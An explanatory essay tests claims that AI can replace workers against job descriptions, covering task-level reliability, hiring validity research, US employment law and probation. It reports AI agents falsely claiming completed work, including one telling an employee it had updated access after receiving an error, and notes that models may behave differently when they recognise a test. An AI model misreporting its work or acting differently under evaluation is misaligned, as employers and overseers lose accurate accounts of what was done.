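# Can an AI system do every task in a job? Testing replacement claims against a job description

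## What does it mean to say that AI can replace a worker?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do work that employers also pay people to do, such as writing reports, reconciling accounts, drafting contracts and producing software. Anyone who says such a system can replace a worker is comparing it with a job, the set of tasks an employer hires a person to do. Company leaders, economists and journalists make this comparison in different ways, using evidence that ranges from exam results to estimates of which occupations AI might affect. A stricter approach is to check one system against each task in one job description, the employer's list of what the job involves.

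The word "replace" can mean different things, as a prediction from early 2026 shows. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 11 February, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, predicted "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks", as quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He said of the computer work done by lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff that "most of those tasks will be fully automated by an AI" in 12 to 18 months. Fortune (2026) described the remark as one of a series of similar predictions by AI leaders.

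Suleyman spoke of most tasks, but TechRadar reported a belief that AI would be able to replace white-collar job roles, and TweakTown's headline, *Microsoft's AI boss says AI could replace all white-collar jobs*, changed most tasks to all jobs. By June, Suleyman expected AI to automate mundane tasks and did not expect it to take over white-collar jobs in the next 18 months, according to *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026). *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) described him as the latest AI leader to walk back such comments. The predictions have not stopped. In November, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could replace some entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*).

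The claim that AI can replace a worker can mean several different things. Take an accountant who reconciles accounts, prepares tax returns, explains the figures to clients and answers for the year-end statements. The claim may mean only that AI helps the accountant do each of these tasks faster. It may mean that AI does most of the tasks alone, perhaps including the reconciliations and the returns, while the accountant still deals with clients. It may mean that AI does all of the tasks, so the employer could leave the post empty. Or it may mean that a firm needs fewer accountants, for example because seven using AI can do the work of ten.

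Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another. A system that does most of a job's tasks may be far from able to do the rest. The headcount claim needs separate treatment, because three accountants can lose their posts even if AI does no one's whole job, and a firm that could cut posts may prefer to take on more clients. Suleyman's February wording was about most tasks, the TweakTown headline was about whole jobs, and Amodei's warning is in practice about how many people employers will need.

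### Jobs, occupations and tasks

A task is a distinct piece of work with a recognisable result, such as reconciling an account. A job is the set of tasks that belongs to one post with one employer. An occupation groups similar jobs across many employers. For example, "accountant" covers both the person who keeps a hospital's books and the person who prepares tax returns for restaurants. The difference matters because employers fill jobs, while most research on AI and work deals with occupations.

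Much of that research relies on O*NET, the US Department of Labor's Occupational Information Network database. *Indexing the Impact of AI within the O*NET System* (Putka, Voss and Lewis, 2026) reviewed 19 core studies of AI's effect on work and found that 16 used O*NET data. The database describes over 900 occupations, which together cover over 57,000 jobs, and lists the tasks in each occupation as short statements. O*NET's *Task Statements* gives a total of 18,796 statements for release 30.1, and O*NET gives 18,838 for the newer release 31.0, or roughly 20 for each occupation.

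For example, the entry for human factors engineers and ergonomists, who fit equipment and workplaces to the people using them, includes collecting data by watching people at work, interviewing or surveying users about their needs, inspecting work sites for physical hazards, recommending changes that would make a workplace safer, and writing up the results of tests and investigations. Some of these tasks are desk work that a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, might plausibly do, but others require someone to be in the building.

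O*NET also classifies task statements as "core" or "supplemental". Core tasks have a relevance of at least 67 percent and a mean importance rating of at least 3.0. All other tasks are supplemental. This gives a first indication of which tasks are essential to an occupation, although an employer may have created a particular post specifically for a task that is marginal to the occupation.

Dorsey points out in a chapter for the OECD that the same work can also be described at several levels of generality. The studies in the O*NET review variously used 41 general work activities, 332 intermediate ones, about 2,000 detailed ones, or the task statements themselves. The choice affects whether an AI system appears able to do the work. Almost any modern system can analyse data in some sense, so it passes at the most general level. It is much harder to say whether it can work out from a particular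 factory's injury records which workstation to rebuild, and this is closer to what the employer wants to know. Even a task statement does not specify the records, the deadline or the standard that the result has to meet. One needs the job description for those details, and usually the manager who wrote it.

### Capability, exposure and adoption

Figures about AI and tasks can measure capability, exposure or adoption. Capability is whether a system can do a task to the required standard. Exposure is how much AI could speed up the task or otherwise affect it. Adoption is whether firms actually use AI for it.

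Many of the widely quoted numbers measure exposure, which is defined more loosely than the numbers suggest. In a 2024 study by Eloundou and colleagues, summarised by Putka and colleagues, a task counted as exposed if a GPT model, the type of language model behind ChatGPT, could cut the time it takes by at least half. Human annotators and the model GPT-4 judged this from task descriptions, using a rubric. If a GPT model cut the time an ergonomist needs for a report from eight hours to four, the task would count as exposed, even though the ergonomist would still spend four hours on it. Other studies take no position on replacement. Felten and colleagues, whose 2021 index links AI applications to human abilities, described themselves as "agnostic about whether or when AI will augment or replace human labor". A high exposure score is therefore a reason to look at an occupation more closely, but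 it is poor evidence that a system could do the occupation's tasks unaided.

Records of AI use come closer to measuring adoption, but they are also incomplete. Handa and colleagues (2025), also in the O*NET review, matched millions of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to O*NET tasks and counted how often each task came up. They found that about 36 percent of occupations used AI for at least a quarter of their tasks. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?*, an essay from March 2026, objects that such a count leaves out what people did after asking. If an accountant asks a chatbot about depreciation, finds the answer wrong and does the calculation by hand, the conversation is counted just as it would be if the answer had been useful. A worker's private use of a chatbot also does not mean that the firm has decided to hand over the work.

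A firm may not adopt an AI system that can do a job, or may adopt one that cannot. The Argument gives the example of a doctor's office, where installing an AI scheduler does not speed up the permissions that US health privacy law requires for handling patients' records, so the obstacle is not technical. A firm may also install a system that cannot do the work and learn from its customers that it is failing. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference, argued that no milestone a company could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. This claim is about adoption and adaptation, and is compatible with AI capabilities continuing to rise quickly.

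### The per-task test

The per-task test assesses capability. An examiner takes one named AI system, along with the software that gives it tools and files, and judges whether it can do each task in one job to the pass mark. The pass mark is the quality at which the employer counts the work as done. It does not have to be perfection, because employers do not get perfect work from people either.

The claim that an AI system can do a job means that it can do every essential task in the job to the pass mark. A single essential task that the system cannot do therefore refutes the claim, however many others it does well. Suppose an employer wants an ergonomist whose essential tasks include walking through factories to look for hazards. A system that exists only as software may write excellent reports, but it cannot walk through a factory. If a colleague carries a camera round on its behalf, a person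 is still doing part of the job.

Whether an AI system can replace a worker depends heavily on which tasks count as "essential". Employers sometimes drop tasks or move them to another post, and the system might be able to do a job once the factory visits are removed. But that is a redesigned job, and whoever makes the claim has to say who now looks for the hazards. People may also be tempted to call a task inessential once the system has failed at it, so it is sensible to decide which tasks are essential before the test.

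One attempt is not enough to show that a system cannot do a task, or that it can do it reliably. Small failure rates also add up over many tasks, and averages hide this. A verdict applies only to a particular system at a particular date. If a model cannot do one of a job's tasks in March, the claim that it can do the job is false, but a model released in September may pass. This is a limitation in such a fast-moving field, and a reason to keep the list of failed tasks, which shows what to test again.

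A more basic objection is that a job is more than its tasks. The Argument gives the example of a lawyer who is about to settle a trust dispute between siblings when the client unexpectedly decides to go to court. The lawyer must then rethink the strategy while keeping the client content and looking after the firm's income. On this view, an AI that passes the bar exam has not displaced lawyers because current AI systems complete tasks rather than pursue goals as people do. Putka and colleagues, writing from personnel psychology, likewise propose separate AI indices for task performance and "contextual performance", which is conduct that supports the work but is not a listed task, such as helping a colleague.

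One could answer this objection by adding tasks to the list, such as "revise the strategy when the client's instructions change", and testing those too. This mostly works, but no employer writes down everything a job involves. Failing one essential task is therefore enough to refute the claim that an AI system can replace the worker, but passing every listed task supports the claim only as far as the list captures the job, including noticing what needs doing next. The objection makes the test harder to pass, and it doesn't justify inferring from an exam result that a system can do the whole job.

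### Nilsson's employment test

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. To pass Nilsson's test, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", in a passage reproduced by the Foresight Institute. He meant all kinds of paid work, and his examples included receptionist, paralegal, roofer's helper, dishwasher, and marriage and family counselor. They came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs (Nilsson, 2008, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*). He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

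Nilsson suggested measuring progress on the test by the fraction of jobs that machines can perform acceptably. Because this measure counts only whole jobs, a system that leaves one essential task undone in every job scores zero, however much else it does. Yet the same paper also makes a looser claim, quoted in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), that human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". Most tasks and most jobs are different quantities, but they were evidently easy to confuse long before 2026. Nilsson also left "acceptably" undefined, so a pass mark has to define it.

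Nilsson was more careful to separate capability from adoption. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), notes that later in his paper he set aside whether anyone actually automates the jobs and asked only whether we have the capability to do so. He did this partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested turning the test into a set of vocational exams, one for each job, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. The driving exam is the more convincing of the two because the candidate has to do part of the job.

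Nilsson also opposed building a special-purpose program for each occupation. He wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that could learn any of thousands of jobs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, showed the limits of special-purpose programs. It beat the world champion, but Adams and colleagues observe that it could not apply its skill to another problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They compare this to performing brain surgery on a person each time a new sort of task comes up.

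Teachability matters within a single job too, because the builders of a system cannot foresee everything an employer will want from it. In his history of AI, Nilsson (2010) recalls a challenge he set in 1996 to build a robot that could run errands in an ordinary office building. The robot had to do any task that people could reasonably expect of a machine with its sensors and limbs, including tasks its programmers had never anticipated, and learn from instruction when it did not know how to do one. It also had to work for a year without returning to the factory for reprogramming.

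## Why can a high average score hide an inability to do the job?

An average success rate doesn't show whether a system always fails the same tasks. Suppose a job description lists 20 essential tasks, and two AI systems each go through the whole list many times. System A always passes the same 18 tasks and never passes the other two. System B passes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others. Both average 90%, but A never completes the whole list, while B completes it about 12% of the time.

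The 12% comes from multiplying the success rates of the tasks. Let p₁ be the chance of passing the first task, p₂ the chance of passing the second, and so on up to n tasks. If failures are independent, meaning that failing one task makes failing another neither more nor less likely, then:

chance of passing all n tasks = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

For B, this product is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. For A, it is zero because two of the rates are zero.

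Engineers use the same calculation for a machine that stops when any one of its parts breaks. According to a handbook from the DoD, the US Department of Defense, the team behind the German V-1 missile developed what was probably the first reliability model during the Second World War. If every task has the same success rate, small differences in that rate matter a great deal over 20 tasks:

| Success rate on each task | Chance of passing all 20 |
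|---|---|
| 70% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

An employer who wants a 90% chance of a flawless round therefore needs a success rate of about 99.5% on each task. Rates that high are hard to measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, estimated the length of task, in human working time, that AI agents could complete at a given success rate, but it had too little data for confident estimates at 95%. In February 2026, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, reported that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task agents can complete 99% of the time.

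### Where the formula goes wrong

The 12% figure assumes that B has the same success rate on every task. If B passed ten tasks every time and the other ten 80% of the time, its average would still be 90%, but its chance of a flawless round would fall to about 11%. With 18 tasks at 99% and two at 9%, the chance would be 0.7%. When failures are independent, equal rates give the highest chance of a flawless round for any given average, so 12% is the highest chance possible with a 90% average.

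B is more likely to complete the whole list if its failures occur together. If B misreads the client's instructions at the start of a round, it might fail many tasks in that round and none in the next. If all its failures fell in the same tenth of rounds, it would complete the list 90% of the time. That is the maximum, because the chance of completing every task can't exceed the success rate on the weakest task. For A, the maximum is zero. Spreading failures evenly across rounds can make B less likely to complete the list. If B failed exactly two tasks in every round, a different pair each time, it could still pass each task 90% of the time but would never complete the list.

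Success rates may also change when a system does the work as part of a longer task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, multiplied the success rates for the parts of a single task. On this model, an agent with a 50% chance of succeeding at Monday's work has a 25% chance of succeeding at both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model assumes that the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, but in 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, showed that the METR curve is not enough to determine whether it does, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the risk within each task were constant or rising.

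Zhao also tested directly whether length matters, in four experiments with two openly available models. In each experiment, asking a model for twice as many steps lowered its average accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The experiments used an artificial problem far from office work, but they give reason to doubt that success rates on tasks tested one at a time would hold over a full week of such tasks.

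Retries can change the result much more. If B retries each failed task once, again with a 90% chance of success, its success rate per task rises to 99% and its chance of completing the list rises from 12% to 82%. This assumes that somebody notices every failure. If a colleague catches only 60% of the failures, the chance of completing the list is about 39%. A 60% catch rate is optimistic for one person, since *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that individual inspectors find 40% to 60% of the errors in software and 50% to 60% of those planted in spreadsheets.

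An AI system's failures can be easy to miss. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave AI agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and used software to check the records afterwards. In 81% of failed attempts, the agent had changed a record and ended the conversation as if the work were done. In one case, an employee with read-only access to a system asked for permission to edit. The agent tried to grant it, received an error message, and then told the employee it had updated the access. A manager reading only the conversation would have counted this as a success.

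### Inability and unreliability

A system that never passes a task is unable to do it, and a system that sometimes passes is unreliable at it. One can tell them apart only by repeating the task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) accordingly sorts tasks into those an agent solves every time, sometimes or never. Li and colleagues ran each of their tasks 20 times, and their results for four systems show how much an average can conceal:

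| System | Average success rate | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same average, but Opus 5 failed every attempt on more than twice as many tasks. GPT-6 Astra is close to system A, since three quarters of its tasks had the same result every time. Kimi-K3 is more like system B. It passed 94% of the tasks at least once, more than any of the others, but it passed few of them every time.

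Opus 5 passed 241 of the 507 tasks 20 times in a row. If it had the same 66.5% chance on every task, the expected number of such tasks would be about zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) explains that when tasks differ in difficulty, unbroken runs of success on the same task are more common than the average implies, because the model keeps passing the easy ones. The paper proposes using the gap between the actual and expected numbers of unbroken runs as a diagnostic. Uneven success rates have the opposite effect on a whole job. They make a flawless round less likely, because every round includes the hard tasks.

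Failures cluster by task in other data too. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. When a system attempted the same task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with success rates that depended only on the system and the length of the task, the figure would have been about 60%. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gave 13 agents three attempts at each task. In one class of tasks, 11 of the agents did not get every decision right in all three attempts at any task.

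Other systems resemble B. In *El Agente Gráfico* (2026), which tested agents on scientific computing, GPT-5 passed 94% of single runs and almost always succeeded at least once in three tries. Its chance of ten passes in a row was 53%, close to the 54% that the product formula gives. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also found that agents often fail to repeat a success, and that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy.

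Twenty failures in a row don't quite prove that a system can't do a task, because a system with a 14% success rate would still fail 20 times in a row about one time in 20. The difference may hardly matter to an employer, because somebody else still has to do a task that the system does properly only one time in seven.

Inability and unreliability call for different remedies. Retrying does not help with a task the system cannot do. The employer can give the task to a person, which changes the job, or add a missing tool to the scaffold, the software through which the model acts. Otherwise, it has to wait for a better model. For a task the system does unreliably, retries and checks can be enough if failures are visible and do no lasting damage. A retry does not recover a refund sent to the wrong customer, for example. Li and colleagues reset the records before every attempt, which a real firm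 cannot do. In 43% of the failed attempts they examined, the agent had left behind a change it should not have made.

A and B both fail two tasks per round on average, but A may be easier to work with. It always fails the same two tasks, so a manager can assign those to someone and not check the other 18. B could fail any of the 20, so someone has to check every result. B is closer to being able to do the whole job, but it may still take up more of the staff's time.

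### People would fail the same sum

One objection is that a human employee would fail too, yet nobody concludes that accountants cannot do their jobs. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) notes that people doing non-trivial mental work nearly always leave a few percent of errors undetected. In the studies reviewed in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016), the average error rate was 3.9% per spreadsheet cell. If such errors are independent, a total that depends on 20 cells is right only 45% of the time. Of the 88 working spreadsheets covered in *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009), 94% contained at least one error.

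The objection is right that few jobs require a flawless round. An accountant who sees that a total looks wrong goes back and finds the mistake, or asks a client about a missing invoice, and most errors are caught before they harm anyone. The product formula describes a process that fails as soon as one step fails. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a guide from the US standards institute, gives other models for systems that have a backup part or need only some of their parts to work, and most offices are more like these systems.

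People may also be better than AI agents at repairing their mistakes, although the evidence is only suggestive. In METR's data, people succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, they would have succeeded at about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that they might be correcting earlier failures, but also that the pattern could come from mixing people of different ability. Li and colleagues found that in about 80% of failed attempts, on average across models, the agent had failed to recover from an error or an unsuccessful search. This does not establish why the attempts failed, but office work routinely involves recovering from failed searches.

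The pass mark therefore has to allow a system to notice and correct its own mistakes before it hands over the work. The system should also be free to ask the questions that a competent employee would ask. If a colleague has to find a mistake, the system has not done the task alone, unless the employer would check a person's work in the same way.

The employer also needs to set two standards for each task: how good the result must be, and how often the system must reach that quality. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) found that models' average success rate fell from 60% to 27% when the quality standard rose from minimally sufficient to better than an average worker's output. The required success rate can reasonably start at what a competent person in the post achieves, with a higher rate for tasks where a failure is expensive or hard to undo. One mistake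 in ten might be tolerable in internal meeting notes, but not in payments to suppliers.

This tolerance has to apply to each task separately, over repeated attempts, rather than to the list as a whole. If the employer accepts any round in which a system passes at least 18 of the 20 tasks, system B succeeds 68% of the time and system A succeeds every time, even though A always fails the same two essential tasks.

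Whether B can do the job depends on the employer's standard. B can do the whole job if each task requires a success rate of 85%, but it fails every task if each requires 95%, even though its average is 90% in both cases. A cannot do the job under either standard because it passes only 18 of the tasks.

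## What can be learned from how employers test new hires?

Employers have to judge people before seeing them do the job, and most do so in stages. A hospital hiring an accountant, for example, checks applications for the right degree or licence, then interviews a few candidates about how they have handled late accounts or disputes with suppliers. It may also set a work sample, a representative piece of the job such as reconciling a month of payments that contains some errors. The new accountant spends the first few months on probation, when the hospital can easily end the contract.

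Each stage tends to cost more than the one before and to resemble the actual work more closely. The degree shows that the candidate passed exams, which weren't about this hospital. The interview adds some evidence about past conduct, though only in the candidate's own words. The work sample gives direct evidence about one or two tasks. Probation tests most of the other tasks, including those that nobody thought to put in the job description. A claim that AI can replace accountants that is based on an exam result relies on the kind of evidence employers use to decide whom to interview.

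### How well do hiring methods predict performance?

Psychologists rate a hiring method by its validity, the correlation between candidates' scores and their later performance in the job, which usually means their supervisors' ratings. A correlation of 0 means that the scores don't help to predict performance, and 1 would mean that they predict it perfectly. Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of this research. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, later argued that many of the accepted figures were too high. The old and new estimates compare as follows:

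| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Probation | 0.44 | none |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Years of education | 0.10 | none |

In a structured interview, the interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores each answer. In an unstructured one, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and forms an overall impression.

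Even the best of these correlations leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person. If scores and performance both follow a bell curve, a candidate who does better than most on a work sample with a validity of 0.33 has a 61% chance of doing better than most in the job, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With the older figure of 0.54, the chance would be 68%, and for years of education it is 53%.

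The gain can still be worth a lot of money to an employer. Schmidt and Hunter report that in managerial and professional jobs, a worker at the 84th percentile produces 48% more than an average one. With a validity of 0.33, a candidate who scores at the 84th percentile on the work sample should on average produce about 16% more than an average candidate. Such a test helps a firm that hires hundreds of people, but it would be a poor basis for certifying that a particular person can do every task.

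Validity also concerns how well a test ranks candidates. A test could rank ten accountants perfectly whether all or none of them are competent. To find out whether an AI system can do a job, the employer has to compare the system's work with a pass mark. Knowing that it came first among several doesn't help much.

The revision stems from a problem that also affects other kinds of testing. Researchers can compare scores with performance only for people who got the job. If a firm hires the top half of applicants on a test, the new hires' scores lie close together, and the correlation is lower than it would be among all applicants. Researchers therefore correct it upwards, in this example by 67%. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, explain that earlier reviews applied the correction from studies of applicants to all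 studies. But about 80% of the studies tested existing staff, whom the firm had chosen in some other way. For those studies, the right correction is usually below 10%.

This can't be why the estimate for work samples fell, because Schmidt and Hunter could not make the correction for that method. Sackett and colleagues say newer data also changed some of the estimates. In a critique of the revision, Oh, Le and Roth described conditions in which larger corrections would be right for existing staff. Sackett and colleagues replied that such conditions are possible but unlikely to be typical.

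Validity also varies widely around these averages from one workplace to another. In the middle 80% of settings, the validity of structured interviews ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. For work samples, the bottom of the range is 0.21, so a cautious employer might prefer them despite their lower average. Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look for studies from situations like their own, and note that a local study is still useful when a published average exists.

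The new ranking matters more for AI than the exact numbers. The five best methods are now all specific to the job: structured interviews, job knowledge tests, work samples, biographical questionnaires scored against actual performance, and assessment centres, which put candidates through simulated exercises. General mental ability is no longer among them, and it drops to twelfth place using only studies from this century, which give it a validity of 0.23. Since the 1960s, psychologists have distinguished between a "sign", a general trait that ought to matter for the job, and a "sample" of the job itself, and samples now predict performance better on average.

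A general AI benchmark is a sign in this sense, and the per-task test is a collection of samples. The evidence from hiring therefore favours the per-task test, although work samples suit only candidates who already know the job. An employer hiring a trainee wants to know how quickly the person will learn, and here general mental ability remains the best predictor that Sackett and colleagues know of.

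### What the law asks of a hiring test

American courts and regulators have also had to decide when a test fits a job. The leading case is Griggs v. Duke Power, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1971. Until 1965, Duke Power, an electricity company, openly confined Black employees at a North Carolina plant to its labor department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job elsewhere in the plant. When the company dropped that rule, it required a high school diploma to transfer out of the department. It later let existing employees qualify by passing two general tests instead, one of intelligence and one of mechanical comprehension.

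These requirements kept out far more Black than white workers, and the company had never checked whether they were related to the work. White employees without diplomas who had joined the better departments before the diploma rule were still doing their jobs well. The Court held unanimously that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited such requirements unless the employer could show that they related to job performance, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. It said a test had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

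The diploma turned out to be unnecessary for the work. With AI, people usually make the opposite mistake and treat passing an exam as sufficient for the work. Both mistakes involve using a diploma or an exam to judge whether a candidate can do the job, without checking how it relates to the work.

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978, described ways to check whether a hiring test was related to the job. One was content validity, which meant showing that the test was a representative sample of the job. The employer first had to analyze the job and identify the important pieces of work. The closer the test came to that work, in its content and its setting, the stronger the employer's case. Employers could not use content validity to defend a test of intelligence, common sense or leadership, because such traits are not themselves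 pieces of work. They also could not use it to defend a test of skills that new staff would learn on the job.

A typing test is easy to defend when the job is typing all day. But if a secretary types for two hours and spends the rest of the day arranging meetings and calming visitors, the test covers only the typing, and the employer needs other evidence that the applicant can do the other work.

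Disability law addresses which of a job's tasks are essential. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, an employer may not reject a disabled applicant who can perform the job's essential functions, with reasonable accommodation if necessary. It can't turn down such an applicant for being unable to do a marginal task that a colleague could easily take over. The regulations treat a function as essential if, for example, the job exists to perform it or few other employees are available to do it.

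The time spent on a function is one piece of evidence for whether it is essential, but it can mislead. The regulators' guidance gives the example of a firefighter, who may seldom have to carry an unconscious adult out of a burning building. This function is still essential because being unable to do it would have serious consequences. An AI system could likewise cover 98% of an accountant's hours and still be unable to do something essential, such as recognising and stopping a fraudulent payment.

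The law also provides some protection against changing a job's requirements after the fact. A job description counts as evidence of what is essential if the employer wrote it before advertising the post or interviewing anyone. It isn't conclusive, because regulators and courts also look at what people in the post actually do. Employers may set their own standards of quality and speed. A firm that requires its typists to type 75 words per minute need not explain why 65 would not be enough, but it must hold its existing typists to the same standard.

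These rules exist to protect people from unfair exclusion, and an AI system has no claim to that protection. The incentives also differ, because an employer who wants to keep someone out may be tempted to call too many tasks essential, while a company selling an AI system has reason to call too few essential. Writing the list of essential tasks and the pass marks in advance helps prevent both.

The idea of accommodation also applies fairly well to AI systems. An employer may have to give a blind accountant software that reads documents aloud, but it does not have to reassign the essential parts of the job to somebody else. Similarly, it is fair to give an AI system suitable tools before testing it, but not to have a colleague do an essential task for it.

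### Why employers use probation

Probation is useful because tests before hiring are not good enough to replace it. An economic model that Boyan Jovanovic published in 1979 explains why. In the model, a worker's productivity depends on the match with a particular job, so the same accountant may do badly at a hospital and well at a chain of restaurants. Neither the employer nor the worker knows in advance how good the match is. They find out from the work, and each month's results are only a rough guide because luck affects them too.

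The estimate improves with time. If luck in one month is independent of luck in the next, an average over four months has half the random error of a single month, and an average over 16 months has a quarter. Workers stay if they learn that the match is good and leave to try another if it is poor. People who have been in a job for years are therefore less likely to leave than new hires, because most of the bad matches have already ended.

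An AI system can also suit one employer better than another. It might reconcile accounts well at a firm with tidy digital records and fail at one where half the invoices are photographs. A trial at the first firm is useful evidence, but the second still has to test the system on its own invoices.

Schmidt and Hunter give probation a validity of 0.44, below their figure for work samples, although it usually lasts six to eight months and consists of the job itself. They suggest that one reason it can fail in practice is that supervisors dislike dismissing people, and many gradually lower the standard for acceptable work instead. A manager who has spent months installing an AI system may be similarly tempted, which is another reason to set the pass mark before the trial.

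People may also behave differently while on trial. Ichino and Riphahn, in *Absenteeism and Employment Protection*, followed 858 people hired by a large Italian bank between January 1993 and February 1995. The bank could dismiss them at will during their first three months, and after that Italian law gave them strong protection. They spent 0.68% of their working time on sick leave during probation and 1.50% during the rest of the first year. Over a working year of 240 days, that would be about 1.6 and 3.6 days off.

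The difference hardly changed when Ichino and Riphahn accounted for the season, the employees' personal characteristics, the bank branch and a general trend over time. The timing also supports their explanation. *The effect of employment protection on worker effort* reports that absence jumped suddenly. If new staff had been learning from their colleagues how much time off was normal, absence should have risen gradually.

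Other studies support this. Riphahn and Thalmaier's *Behavioral Effects of Probation Periods* (1999) found that absences among white-collar and public-sector workers jumped when probation ended. Jacob's *The Effect of Employment Protection on Worker Effort* studied a 2004 agreement that let principals in Chicago's public schools dismiss teachers with less than five years' experience for any reason. The agreement reduced teacher absences by roughly 10%.

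Absence is not the same as poor work, and the extra days of absence at the bank may not have been shirking. Ichino and Riphahn note that people who come to work mildly ill may infect colleagues or get worse themselves. But the results show that an employer can't assume conduct during a trial will continue afterwards.

Short tests have the same weakness. Sackett and colleagues distinguish maximum performance, which is what people achieve when they try their hardest, from typical performance, which is what they achieve over a long period. Their example is a 1980s US Army research project in which soldiers did tasks such as repairing a broken radio while an observer ticked off each step. Most soldiers probably tried hard for the short time someone was watching. The results would show whether they could repair a radio, but not how carefully they would do it on an ordinary day.

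An AI system will not take more sick leave once its trial ends, the way a new hire might, but the trial may still differ from ordinary use. For example, the vendor's engineers may be on hand, the records may be unusually clean, or a manager may be reading every result. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. An employer therefore has reason to keep checking some of the work after the trial.

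### Where the comparison with people breaks down

An employer can infer from an exam pass that a person has skills the exam didn't test. Someone who has passed the accountancy exams can almost certainly read a smudged invoice, understand an instruction from the boss and notice that a page is missing. The exams don't test these skills because nearly all candidates have them.

A person's good result in a test is evidence that they can do the tasks behind it, but the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*, calls drawing the same conclusion about an AI system "altogether unreliable". Tasks that are easy for people may be hard for a machine, and vice versa. Small changes in the wording of a question, which a person would hardly notice, may change the machine's answer. Human exams also never reward a candidate for saying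 "I don't know", although recognising when you don't know is important in many jobs.

A system may also pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Davis describes a test of whether programs understood logic, in which a program read two sentences and had to say whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. It later emerged that a program could often get the answer from the second sentence alone, because the people paid to write the sentences had used shortcuts, such as adding a "not" to produce a contradiction.

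Hernández-Orallo gives a more general explanation in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*. Psychologists group skills into abilities partly because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, which may not be true of machines. He notes that developers had built systems that excelled at particular intelligence tests but could do nothing else.

Many of these examples are out of date. Davis was writing when GPT-3, a 2020 language model, was new, and he mentions programs that could translate English into French but could not answer a question in French. A current general-purpose model can do both. In his November 2025 essay *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, the business school professor Ethan Mollick also observes that AI benchmarks taken together seem to measure some underlying ability. Newer and larger models are generally better at most tasks.

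This weakens Davis's objection but doesn't remove it. If models that are better at mathematics are usually also better at drafting contracts, a benchmark can help an employer choose between two models, but it can't show that the chosen model has no gaps. Li and colleagues found that models with almost the same average can differ widely in how many tasks they never pass. An accountant's exam result is informative partly because employers can assume that any adult has many basic abilities, which they would have to check in an AI system.

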